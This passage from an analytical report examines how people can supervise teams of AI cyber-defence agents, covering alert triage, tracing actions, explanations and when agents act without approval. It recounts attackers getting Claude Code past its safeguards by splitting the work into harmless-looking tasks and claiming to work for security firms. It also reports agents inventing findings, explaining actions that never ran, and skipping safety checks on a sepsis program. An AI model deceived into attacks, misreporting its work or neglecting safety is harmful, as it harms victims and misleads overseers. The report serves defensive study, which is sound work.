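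Sawyer and colleagues also propose that an attacker could deliberately lower the share of alerts that are real. In this "prevalence denial attack", the attacker floods a network with activity that trips the detectors but looks harmless to a person. If an attacker caused 109 such alerts a day at the example company, the share of real alerts would fall from 8% to 4% and the checking time would double to 36 hours, because the supervisor would have to open each decoy to see that it was harmless.

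### How analysts cope

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from handling too many alerts, most of them unimportant. Analysts often ignore much of what their systems show them, according to *CINTEL for Cybersecurity*, from the Australian science agency CSIRO. It also describes a 2025 review by Tariq and colleagues at CSIRO, published in *ACM Computing Surveys*, which covers the causes of alert fatigue and the limits of current remedies.

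*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes overloaded analysts who write blanket rules to hide categories of alert, skim the queue by severity, and rely too heavily on their tools' severity scores. An attacker whose activity triggers only hidden or low-ranked alerts may go unnoticed. The Capita alert had the second-highest priority, so an analyst with time only for the top category would not have opened it.

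However, supervisors can't avoid skipping some alerts. If the example company's supervisor can spend 8 hours a day on alerts, they can review 48 of the 109. A random 48 would include about 4 of the 9 real ones. A perfect ranking would put all 9 first, and the supervisor would finish reviewing them in an hour and a half.

The best-known case of an ignored alert is the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a newly installed detection tool found the attackers' malware, and staff in Bangalore passed the alert to the main security team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The tool could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues think the team may have been sceptical of the alert. They add that most centres avoid automated decisions that might disrupt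 the business, because false alarms have made them distrust their tools. False alarms may therefore have contributed both to the team's inaction and to the decision to switch off automatic deletion.

Cases like this make analysts look more careless than they probably were. Investigators know which alert mattered, but the analysts saw it among many others that they were right to ignore.

Recent surveys suggest that many teams are overloaded, though most of the figures come from companies that sell a remedy. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which two-thirds of teams could not keep pace. It also says that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. *SOC analysts face alert overload, duplicate effort, survey finds* (Williams, 2025) describes a survey of 200 security professionals by the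 software company Devo, in which 84% said that analysts at their organisation unknowingly investigated the same incident several times a month.

*Alert fatigue explained*, a page by the detection-tool seller Vectra AI, cites a report by Microsoft and the research firm Omdia that puts false positives at 46% of alerts. This is less than half the 99% that the lead analyst gave Alahmadi and colleagues. The gap could come from different tools or from different views on whether alerts triggered by harmless activity count as false positives, so it doesn't necessarily mean that detectors have improved.

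### Can sorting agents take over the load?

The obvious remedy is software that closes harmless alerts before anyone reads them. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on a team of language-model agents built for this job, cites earlier systems that reportedly cut workload substantially while missing few real attacks. One of them, AACT, learns from analysts' past decisions, closes alerts it classifies as harmless and forwards the critical ones. Radiant Security and Dropzone AI sell agents that investigate alerts from start to finish, and both advertise large gains in speed.

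Such results are hard to check from outside. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Security Operations* and found that it relies too much on proprietary datasets. A company's own alerts may also contain far more benign triggers than the data its agent learned from. Yang and colleagues know of no public benchmark that includes benign triggers and failed attacks as separate categories. They warn that mixing these with other alerts makes it hard to train software to recognise successful attacks. If analysts have been closing certain alerts without reading them, an agent that imitates them may also learn that shortcut.

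Suppose the example company's sorting agent discards 90 of the 100 false alarms, and also 1 of the 9 real alerts. The supervisor then receives 18 alerts, and checking them takes 3 hours instead of 18. Eight of the 18 alerts, or nearly half, are real, compared with about one in seven for the Cry Wolf group that saw more false alarms.

The missed attack is now among 91 discarded alerts. Checking them all would take 15 hours and cancel the time saved. If the supervisor checks 10 at random each day, which takes 100 minutes, the chance of finding that day's missed attack is only 11%. People also seem to do worst at tasks like looking for one real alert among 91, and here they have an agent's assurance that every one is harmless.

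Sampling is still useful for measuring the agent. Over 30 days the supervisor would check 300 discarded alerts and find about three real ones, enough to show that the agent misses attacks and perhaps which kinds. The company could then correct the agent, although most of the attacks would already have gone through. If the agent wrote summaries that cut each check to 2 minutes, the supervisor could check all 91 in about 3 hours, but would be judging the agent's account of the evidence, which might leave out an important detail.

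Automation is easier to supervise when its job is narrow. In 2020, the supercomputing facility that Yang and colleagues studied introduced a system that handles some kinds of alert in real time without human involvement, for example by blocking the address responsible. Staff can decide in advance which alerts qualify, so they do not need to review a new judgement each time.

Giving agents more freedom may leave analysts with a new queue of decisions to check. In *Running on Empty*, Bischoping (2026) uses the term "agent fatigue" for analysts who once had too many alerts and now have too many automated decisions to review, which they may start approving out of habit. Bischoping works for Tanium, a security software company, and offers the idea as an industry observation, without measurements.

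At the example company, the size of that queue would depend on what the other agents do with the alerts that get through. If the isolation and account agents both act on all 18 alerts, the supervisor has to check 36 actions as well as the alerts, and undo the 20 actions that are mistakes. At 3 minutes per action, this adds 1 hour and 48 minutes, so the total is still under 5 hours, far below the original 18 hours. But 3 minutes is enough only if the supervisor can quickly tell which agent did what, and why.

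## Why is it hard to tell what several interacting agents are doing?

Tracing an action to its cause is difficult even with four agents, because each agent changes the network that the others observe. The agents can therefore affect one another without exchanging messages. When the patching agent replaces a file, the detection system registers a changed file. When the isolation agent disconnects a server, every program that relies on it starts reporting errors.

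### Pairs and chains

A group of n agents contains n(n − 1) / 2 pairs, so four agents form 6 pairs and twenty form 190. If each pair produced one misunderstanding every 100 days, the example company would have about one every 17 days with four agents and almost two a day with twenty. Five times as many agents would cause about 32 times as many misunderstandings.

Some mistakes also pass through several agents in turn. Four agents can act in 24 different orders. With twenty agents, there are 116,280 ways to pick four and put them in order. Most of these sequences will never occur, since many agents don't affect each other, but a supervisor can't tell which ones to rule out without knowing how the agents and the network's programs depend on one another.

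The network adds its own difficulties, according to Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in *Cyber C2*, a conceptual paper by Australian defence scientists. They call a system complex when its parts and interactions are too diverse for a person to comprehend the whole. Networks also change quickly and easily. A few altered bits in the right place can disable a system or redirect a large share of internet traffic, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its effects.

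### An attack that never happened

One night the example company's patching agent updates a server that checks passwords for the backup system.

| Time | What happens | What the supervisor's alert screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The patching agent replaces 40 system files and restarts the server | Nothing |
| 02:04 | The detection system finds the changed files, and the sorting agent ranks the alert as probable tampering | Critical alert: system files altered |
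| 02:05 | The isolation agent disconnects the server | Server isolated |
| 02:06 | The nightly backup program starts trying to log in, and fails 30 times because nothing can check its password | Repeated failed logins |
| 02:11 | The account agent treats the failures as password guessing and locks the backup program's account | Account locked |

On the screen, this looks like the work of an intruder who tampered with a server and then tried to guess a password. A supervisor who believes this will leave both restrictions in place and search for an intruder who doesn't exist, while the company goes without a backup. Checking the agents one by one won't reveal a fault, because each of them did its job.

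The patching agent's change record would show the cause. It should list the server, the time and a fingerprint of each new file (a short code calculated from the file's contents). If the fingerprints match those of the 40 altered files in the alert, the update explains the alert. Matching times are not enough, because an attacker could tamper with files during planned maintenance. For the failed logins, the supervisor needs the login system's error code, which would be "server unreachable" rather than "wrong password". These records may be in separate systems, and neither would appear as an alert.

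The supervisor also needs to know the order of events to repair the damage. Reconnecting the server alone leaves the backup account locked. If the supervisor unlocks the account before reconnecting the server, the backup program fails again and the account agent locks the account again.

### Commands that leave no trace

A log can also omit the event that matters. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* describes a case from CAGE Challenge 4, a competition in which five agents each defend their own part of a simulated network. The organisers designed it to test teams of trained agents (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*). A team loses points when the attacker disrupts services or the simulated users cannot work.

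Actions in this simulator take time. Restoring a computer, for example, takes five steps. If a new command arrives while an agent is busy, the simulator discards it without an error message. The log then shows "Sleep" for that step, the same entry it shows when an agent chooses to do nothing.

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) tested a scripted supervisor, a program that ordered two published teams of trained agents to restore infected computers. One team carried out 60.5% of the orders and the other 35.8%. When the script held each order until the agent receiving it was free, both teams carried out about 99%.

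The lost orders had misled the researchers into concluding that one team was harder to direct than the other, when its agents had only been busy more often. Against a more destructive attacker, the script had recovered 14% of the extra damage with that team and 49% with the other. Once the orders got through, the figures were 59% and 67%, with overlapping margins of error.

A human supervisor could make the same mistake and stop giving orders to agents that never received them. The log must therefore record both the commands that people and agents issue and the actions that follow.

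Past behaviour can also be a weak guide to what agents will do next. For one of the teams, Rice and colleagues attribute about 89% of the variation in single-episode scores to randomness in the agents' own choices and its consequences, and the rest to differences between the scenarios. A supervisor who watches such a team handle an incident well therefore learns little about how it would handle the same incident again.

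### Why a trained agent's choice is hard to read

Most agents in CAGE Challenge 4 receive 92 numbers describing their part of the network and choose from more than 80 actions. A trained agent's weights turn these numbers into a score or probability for each action. No step in the calculation has to correspond to a reason a person would give, such as "this server is infected".

Dotterrer and colleagues, of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, argue that a supervisor has to understand why an agent acted before they can decide whether to intervene or account for the action afterwards. Without an explanation, the supervisor also can't predict the agent's next action or improve the agent after a mistake. These are expert judgements based on a literature review and three months of weekly discussions.

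They also cite research showing that a wrong decision damages people's trust in a machine, and that the methods people use to repair trust with each other work much less well for an AI agent. After the false attack, the example company's supervisor might stop trusting the isolation agent, even though the problem was a missing maintenance record.

People can watch what the agents do instead of reading their weights, but this may not explain much. In *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense*, Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues trained several kinds of agent for CAGE Challenge 4 and recorded their most common action at each stage of an attack. The agents tended to act more forcefully once the attacker controlled a machine, but they often ran another analysis even when the attacker had full control. The researchers found no consistent link between the attacker's activity and the defenders'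 reactions, and they judged the agents unsuitable for real networks.

Reading the agents' messages might not have helped a supervisor understand their decisions either. Each agent could send the others eight bits at a time, and Rigoni and colleagues tried having the agents use these to announce an intended action or report signs of infection. The messages brought no lasting improvement in the team's score.

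Training can make it even harder to tell what each agent contributed. The agents learned best when they all received the same team score, and worse when each was scored on its own part of the network. However, a shared score measures the team's performance without identifying which agent's actions helped.

Hand-written rules avoid much of this opacity, and an entry that used them won the original competition. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that the best entry without them finished fifth.

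An agent's behaviour may also make sense only to someone who knows what another agent is doing. In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, Cheah, Stone and colleagues trained agents to protect the electronics in a simulated convoy of military vehicles. Early on, the agents learned to disable or block equipment before any attack could begin. The attack then never worked, so other agents had nothing to respond to and learned to do nothing. Someone examining only an idle agent might have thought it was broken.

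People can still work out what a very simple agent is doing. In a later test, the convoy's defence failed when the attack came from one particular GPS unit. Cheah and colleagues could list the isolation agent's responses in a three-line table, which showed that it reacted to this attack by disconnecting a distance sensor. An agent with 92 inputs can face far too many situations to list in such a table.

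### When no agent takes charge of the whole

Language-model agents leave a transcript of what they wrote and did, so researchers can look for where a team went wrong. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts to investigate why a team can act less safely than a single agent running the same model. The tasks came from software development and consulting, not network defence, and all the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

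In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between patient safety and lower costs. In one version of the task, a single agent did all the work, and in the other, a project manager agent split it among eight coding agents.

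With a model called Mythos Preview, the team's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But when recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing one agent, or a team on another task, would not have predicted these results.

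The researchers used another model to check the transcripts for whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed harm to patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did each of these less often than a single agent, and the other models showed similar signs. The gap averaged 24 points across the models, but shrank to 4 when the researchers accounted for these behaviours. Srinivasan and colleagues call this pattern diffusion of responsibility, because agents kept to their assigned parts and left problems elsewhere for someone else. The evidence was weaker in the news task, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

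Several obvious remedies proved unreliable. Group chat helped some teams on the sepsis task but did not help consistently. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close it either.

The best results came from combining two changes. The project manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one agent became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. In the news task, it nearly closed the gap for all but one model, which remained 8 points behind. The specification seems to have made the agents more cautious, while the safety lead made the team more likely to test and repair the program.

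The example company has a similar gap in responsibility. Its agents patch, sort, isolate and lock, but none is assigned to check that the backup system still works afterwards.

### Coordinating agents and shared logs

A coordinating agent is one way to fill that gap. It also simplifies communication, since twenty agents need only 20 links to a coordinator, instead of 190 to each other. Cheah and colleagues used this arrangement for their convoy, where low-level agents send information to a higher-level agent that decides between their actions. If the agents had communicated directly as equals, their information would have arrived one time step late, when an agent might already have made a bad choice. Each agent would also have had to be trained for a particular set of teammates.

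However, the teams that Srinivasan and colleagues studied did badly even though they had a coordinator, the project manager. Requiring the coding agents to report safety concerns to it did not reliably help. A coordinator that only assigns work is apparently not enough. At the example company, it would need to have access to the patching schedule, be able to stop the isolation agent, and test important services after each change. Even then, agents could affect each other through the network, and a single error or prompt injection in the coordinator could misdirect all four agents.

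A shared log is less risky because it doesn't control anything. Each entry could record the command, whether the agent carried it out, and the event that prompted it. The supervisor could then trace the locked account to the failed logins and the isolated server to the tampering alert.

The trail would stop there, because an agent can only record causes it has information about. The sorting agent had none about the update, so it could not record the update as the reason for the changed files. Another program would have to compare file fingerprints across the records and suggest that connection. It would also have to connect the isolation to the failed logins, which the account agent classified as password guessing.

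### Do explanations improve decisions?

Explanations may help the supervisor judge individual steps. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) tested four styles of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each style, and each alert came with a recommendation from an AI system. The "what if" style stated what would have changed the recommendation, such as the sender not being on a list of known threats.

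| Style of explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 seconds | 37.5 | 54.2 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds | 42.1 | 62.7 |
| What if | 78% | 21.2 seconds | 58.3 | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar with more detail on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds | 49.6 | 77.9 |

The style of explanation clearly affected people's decisions, but the top two styles differed by only about four answers out of 96, which was not statistically significant. The experiment can't show whether an explanation is better than none, because everyone received one.

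Better judgement is also hard to separate from greater confidence. The trust score measures how much people trusted the system, not whether they trusted it at the right times. Testing that would require comparing people's decisions on correct and incorrect recommendations, which Rajhans does not report separately. Novices sometimes accepted the written reasons uncritically, which suggests that fluent prose can make people more confident than they should be. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and describes the study's design advice as preliminary.

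Few other experiments can settle the matter. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how such signals affect analysts' decisions. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, note that a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems covered mostly laboratory work and did not include cyber security. Dotterrer and colleagues write that the main methods of explaining trained agents remain unvalidated in operational defence.

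More explanation isn't always better. Dotterrer and colleagues cite research in which too much explanation overloaded people, and other work suggesting that teams miss or disregard explanations that arrive outside their usual channels. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* identifies practical obstacles, including methods that slow down a live investigation and explanations that don't correspond to security concepts.

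An explanation may even describe an action that never happened. In a CAGE Challenge 4 experiment by Castro and colleagues, a language-model agent gave a reason for each action it chose. Rice and colleagues point to 101 of the 499 recorded choices, in which the agent typically decided to analyse a computer while still setting up a decoy. The simulator discards commands sent at such moments, so the agent gave reasons for actions it never carried out.

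In the false attack, the supervisor might miss the cause even if every agent gave an accurate explanation. The isolation agent would cite the critical alert, and the account agent would cite 30 failed logins. A "what if" explanation from the sorting agent might be more useful. For example, it could state that the alert would have ranked low if the files had belonged to an approved update. The supervisor would then know to check the patching record.

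### What a summary hides

A summary saves the supervisor from reading every log and explanation, but like a group command, it does so by removing detail. For the false attack, it might read, "Two threats contained. One server isolated, one account locked." This counts the actions correctly but presents the agents' interpretation as fact. It omits the update, because successful maintenance is not a threat, and the order of events, which would have shown that the failed logins began only after the isolation.

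Numerical summaries have similar problems. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) rates its defenders partly on measures that people can easily understand, such as the share of clean machines and the number of unnecessary recoveries. These are more informative than a single team score. But if the company isolates one healthy server out of 2,000 computers, the share of clean machines stays at 100%, no matter what depends on that server.

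The definition of a correct action also matters. Rice and colleagues found that the share of "correct" restorations depended on whether they compared each one with the true state of the network or with the evidence the agents had kept. A real supervisor has only the evidence, so a summary that lists 95% of actions as correct may mean that 95% looked justified to the agents that took them.

The supervisor could ask for a summary that separates observations from interpretations and links each statement to the records behind it. The summary should also list recent maintenance on the affected machines and any scheduled work that failed to finish. On the night of the false attack, the most useful entry would have been that the backup had not run.

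## Is a human decision too slow to stop an attack?

A supervisor needs time to read records and check explanations, and an intruder can keep working in the meantime. Some researchers and officials therefore conclude that automated defences should act without waiting for a person. Their argument depends only on speed, so it would apply even to a supervisor who never made a mistake.

### The case for acting without asking

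Phister wrote in 2012 that people in a fast engagement "can't collect, process, decide and act fast enough" to keep up. He added that requiring a person's approval could be catastrophic when events take milliseconds, but may do little harm when the person has minutes or hours to think.

Phister illustrated his case with charts, including one that scores the four human positions in peace, crisis and war. According to the footnotes, the data are illustrative, not actual values. He says he "postulated" his conclusions, which, like his timescales, are untested.

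A NATO research group discussed the idea at a workshop in Prague in October 2017. In *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018) call for agents that react "far faster than human reaction time", before malicious software can do major damage or disable the agents.

Two participants, Benjamin Blakely and Paul Theron, sketched how such an agent might decide. It first looks for a known pattern it can act on with confidence. If it finds none, it draws on the results of its past actions. If it still has no acceptable answer, it asks a person, provided it can reach one and has time. Otherwise it estimates the outcomes of its options a few moves ahead. As a last resort, it falls back on behaviour people chose beforehand, such as doing nothing or acting with less confidence than usual.

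This design saves the person's time for difficult cases. But in a fast attack, the agent would have to handle those cases alone, after its more reliable methods had failed.

The NATO argument is also partly about communication. An agent on a military vehicle may lose its connection to the operator, and then even an instant human decision would not reach it. The example company's supervisor rarely has this problem.

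The technology journalist David Geer takes the argument further in *The Intent Architect* (2026), an essay published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. He describes a "latency trap" in which attackers move at machine speed while defenders wait 20 minutes for someone to approve a response. He gives no source for the 20 minutes. Geer wants people to set goals in advance and review the results afterwards.

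Under Geer's sample instruction, an agent must keep core services running 99.9% of the time and instantly isolate any machine that shows unauthorised movement. The 99.9% target allows about 43 minutes of downtime over 30 days. If the suspicious machine runs a core service, isolating it for an hour would exceed that limit, but leaving it connected would violate the isolation requirement. The agent still needs a rule for choosing between the two requirements.

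Governments have adopted similar language. Britain's planned Cyber Shield is meant to counter attackers who could "move at machine speed", according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Computer Weekly quotes the intelligence agency GCHQ's description of it as "machine-speed cyber defence". But much of the plan involves finding and fixing weaknesses before an attack, when a short wait for human approval does little harm.

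### How fast attackers move

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. Among criminal intrusions in 2025, the average was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. CrowdStrike says the average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. Salivio (2026) reports in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* that data theft began within four minutes of first access in one intrusion.

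The average and the record do not show how many intruders would reach another computer within a given response time. As an illustration, suppose that the average is 29 minutes and that an intruder who has not yet reached another computer is equally likely to do so in any minute. About 16% would then do so within 5 minutes, 50% within 20 minutes and 87% within an hour, so an approval that took 20 minutes would come too late for half of intruders. The real pattern could be quite different.

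Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in, then hand their access to another group that steals data or installs ransomware. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident investigation business Mandiant, reports that the median time from first access to hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026).

The hand-off time has fallen to 22 seconds because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group can start work as soon as it connects, but the 22 seconds do not include the time it then takes to do any damage. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

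Other intruders work more slowly. Kutscher reports a median of 14 days between a break-in and its discovery, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had infiltrated a company. Mandiant attributes most of the overall rise to these two kinds of case. In 48% of investigations, the first evidence came from outside the organisation.

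Both companies sell security services and see only some of the world's attacks. Mandiant investigates incidents serious enough for someone to ask for its help, so its figures may not describe the many attacks that ordinary defences stop.

### How long people take

Neither company's headline figures measure how long defenders took to decide. An appendix to Phister's paper separates the time needed to receive information, notice what is happening, understand it, decide and act. If two people have to agree, they can't act until the slower one has decided.

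| What the time covers | Time | Type of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to the next computer | 29 minutes | Average, criminal intrusions | CrowdStrike |
| First access to the next computer | 27 seconds | Record | CrowdStrike |
| First access to hand-off | 22 seconds | Median, where a hand-off occurred | Kutscher |
| Break-in to discovery | 14 days | Median | Kutscher |
| Judging one prepared alert | 16 to 23 seconds | Laboratory medians | Cry Wolf experiment |
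| Alert to human response | 58 hours | One case | ICO, on Capita |

The laboratory times are the total time for the Cry Wolf task divided by its 50 alerts. Rajhans's participants took about as long. A real investigation takes longer, because the analyst has to collect evidence that the experimenters had already put on the screen. Even so, the gap between 20 seconds and 58 hours suggests that the decision itself took up very little of Capita's delay.

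An analyst who met Capita's one-hour target would have acted well before the attacker reached an administrator account. Either an agent or a second analyst could have removed the delay.

Approval time matters even less when an intruder has gone unnoticed for a long time. If the attacker has been inside for 14 days before being detected, skipping a 20-minute approval shortens their stay by about 0.1%. Acting faster helps mainly when defenders detect the attack early and the attacker moves quickly.

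### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

AI could help many more attackers move quickly. In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

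According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), human attackers chose the targets and Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers divided the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies. Groups of agents then searched networks, found weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data they took. At its peak, the system made several requests per second.

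People stepped in mainly to approve three steps: the move from searching a network to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, the AI worked for 1 to 4 hours to find a weakness and break in, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, the AI spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes on review and approval.

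The campaign partly supports the argument that human decisions are too slow. One defender could not approve a response to every request when several arrived each second, especially if the attack came from many agents at once. But the attackers also kept people in the loop, and each stage took hours. A defender who noticed the early searching might have had time to consider a response, even if approval took 20 minutes.

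The attackers also needed to check their agents' work, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's evidence covers the attackers' use of Claude, not how quickly the victims noticed or responded.

### Faster attacks on familiar weaknesses

More recently, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on AI-assisted attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). On 24 November 2026 the agency described "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining cheap AI models with software designed to test defences. The software searched more thoroughly than a person, learned from failed attempts at once and cost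 little to run.

But the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The agency judged that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. An AI agent could find in minutes a forgotten password or unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. If the company removes the password before an attack, nobody has to react faster than the agent.

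The attacks were also noisy, which made them easier to detect, but Martin reports that the agency warned future tools may be stealthier. On 1 December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), so the November finding may soon be out of date.

This does not mean that defenders should copy the attackers' methods. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. In *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Chismon cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. An attacker's agent that crashes a server harms someone else's business, whereas the example company's isolation agent would harm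 the company itself.

### When acting at once beats waiting

The choice between acting and waiting therefore depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, L the extra loss an attack causes while a person decides, and C the loss from taking the action by mistake. Assume for now that the person always reaches the right decision.

If the agent acts at once, it makes a mistake only when the alert is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it waits, the company loses extra money only when the alert is real, so the expected cost is p × L. Acting is better when:

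p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

Isolating a computer also disrupts work when the attack is real. The person would order that isolation anyway, so the disruption is roughly the same whether the system acts alone or waits for a decision, and it can be left out of the comparison.

Suppose a delay costs the example company £20,000 when an attack is real. Wrongly isolating a laptop costs £200, and wrongly isolating a vital server costs £180,000. These figures are invented. The last two rows also use the earlier figure that 8% of the company's alerts are real.

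| | Laptop | Vital server |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong action (C) | £200 | £180,000 |
| Extra loss from waiting (L) | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Act at once if p is above | 1% | 90% |
| Expected cost of acting when p is 8% | £184 | £165,600 |
| Expected cost of waiting when p is 8% | £1,600 | £1,600 |

The same alert therefore justifies isolating the laptop immediately but waiting for a person before acting on the server. At 8%, an agent that acts at once is wrong 11 times out of 12, but it still saves money overall if the action costs less than about £1,740 when it is wrong.

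The loss from waiting depends on how long the person takes. Suppose an intruder who reaches a second computer costs the company £40,000. Under the earlier assumption about breakout times, half of intruders do so within 20 minutes, which gives the £20,000 in the table. Other delays give other thresholds:

| Time until the person decides | L | Threshold for the laptop | Threshold for the server |
|---|---|---|---|
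| 5 minutes | £6,300 | 3% | 97% |
| 20 minutes | £20,000 | 1% | 90% |
| 1 hour | £35,000 | 0.6% | 84% |

Within this range, whether to wait for a supervisor depends much more on the harm a mistake would cause than on how fast the supervisor decides. Waiting is worthwhile for the server even if the decision takes an hour, but not for a laptop even if it takes only 5 minutes.

During a much longer delay, the intruder can do far more than reach a second computer. If waiting 58 hours, as Capita did, put £14 million at risk (the amount of its fine), the server's threshold would fall to about 1%, and acting automatically would be far better than waiting that long. But this compares automatic action with a badly understaffed centre, and the company could also raise the server's threshold again by having someone answer the alert within 20 minutes.

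An intruder may also be able to do more damage on a server than on a laptop. If an intruder on the payroll server could do £2.07 million of extra damage while the supervisor decided, the threshold would fall to 8%, and the company would be indifferent between acting and waiting. To set the rule, an organisation therefore needs to know both the cost of shutting a server down and the extra damage an intruder could do during the delay.

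The second table also keeps C fixed, although a slow supervisor takes longer to reverse mistakes too. If a wrongly isolated server costs £9,000 a minute and an attack costs £1,000 a minute, the threshold is 90% after 20 minutes and still 90% after 40, because both costs have doubled. A slow supervisor strengthens the case for automatic action only if the attack's damage grows faster than the cost of the mistake, as it may when an intruder is about to reach a second computer.

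### If the person makes mistakes

The formula assumes that waiting leads to the right decision, but people in the Cry Wolf experiment missed about 15% of genuine alerts and, when half the alerts were false, escalated about 20% of the false ones.

Suppose an attack that the supervisor wrongly dismisses costs £200,000 in total. When the alert is real, waiting now costs £20,000 in 85% of cases and £200,000 in the other 15%, or £47,000 on average. When it is false, waiting avoids only 80% of the cost of a wrong action, because the supervisor makes the same mistake as the agent the rest of the time. The rule becomes:

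p > 0.8C / (0.8C + £47,000)

The laptop's threshold falls from 1% to about 0.3%, and the server's from 90% to 75%. Human error therefore strengthens the case for acting at once, but 8% is still below the server's threshold, so action on the server should wait.

This calculation assumes that no one reverses the agent's action. A supervisor who dismisses 15% of real alerts might also reconnect 15% of infected computers after the agent isolates them, which would cancel most of the gain.

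The supervisor may also fail to notice that the agent was wrong. If a laptop stays disconnected for ten times as long as planned, and C rises from £200 to £2,000, the original formula gives a threshold of 9%. Only 8% of alerts are real, so the agent should then wait for a human decision before disconnecting even a laptop. A company that lets the agent act alone because its mistakes are cheap therefore needs someone to reverse them promptly.

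### If errors share a cause

The formula also treats every alert as a separate event, with its own independent chance of error. This affects both p and C.

One alert at the example company has about an 8% chance of being real. If a second detector with the same accuracy also raised an alert, and its errors were independent of the first's, the chance would rise to 89%. A third such detector would raise it to 99.9%, high enough to justify isolating the vital server at once.

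But in the false alarm about the backup system, one software update caused both the changed files and the failed logins. An agent that counted them as independent evidence would calculate an 89% probability of an attack, even though the second alert added almost no new evidence. Agreement between agents justifies faster action only when they rely on independent evidence.

Mistakes also do more harm when several systems make them for the same reason. Kott and colleagues give the example of network gateways, the devices that pass traffic between networks, which might each learn to slow down when a single source suddenly sends much more traffic. That may be sensible for one gateway, but if all of them learn the same response, the whole network could slow down in an emergency, when people need it most.

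The same problem could affect the example company's laptops. Suppose the £200 cost represents two hours without a laptop, at £100 an hour. If a faulty rule isolates 1,500 laptops at once and staff can reconnect 25 an hour, reconnecting them all takes 60 working hours, and the average laptop is out of use for 30. The cost per laptop rises to £3,000, the total reaches £4.5 million, and the threshold increases from 1% to 13%.

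Under the original rule, the agent would have been right to isolate any one of those laptops, but wrong to isolate all of them. Defensive software has caused outages in practice. The company could require approval once the agent had isolated, for example, 20 laptops in an hour. That would limit the damage from a faulty rule, but it would also slow the response to a real, fast-spreading attack.

### Which actions the speed argument covers

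The argument from speed is strongest for small, reversible actions against attacks that could spread within minutes. Isolating an ordinary laptop, locking an ordinary user's account and blocking one outside address usually fit this description. The company should let its agents take these actions immediately, as long as it limits how many they can take at once and has someone ready to undo mistakes.

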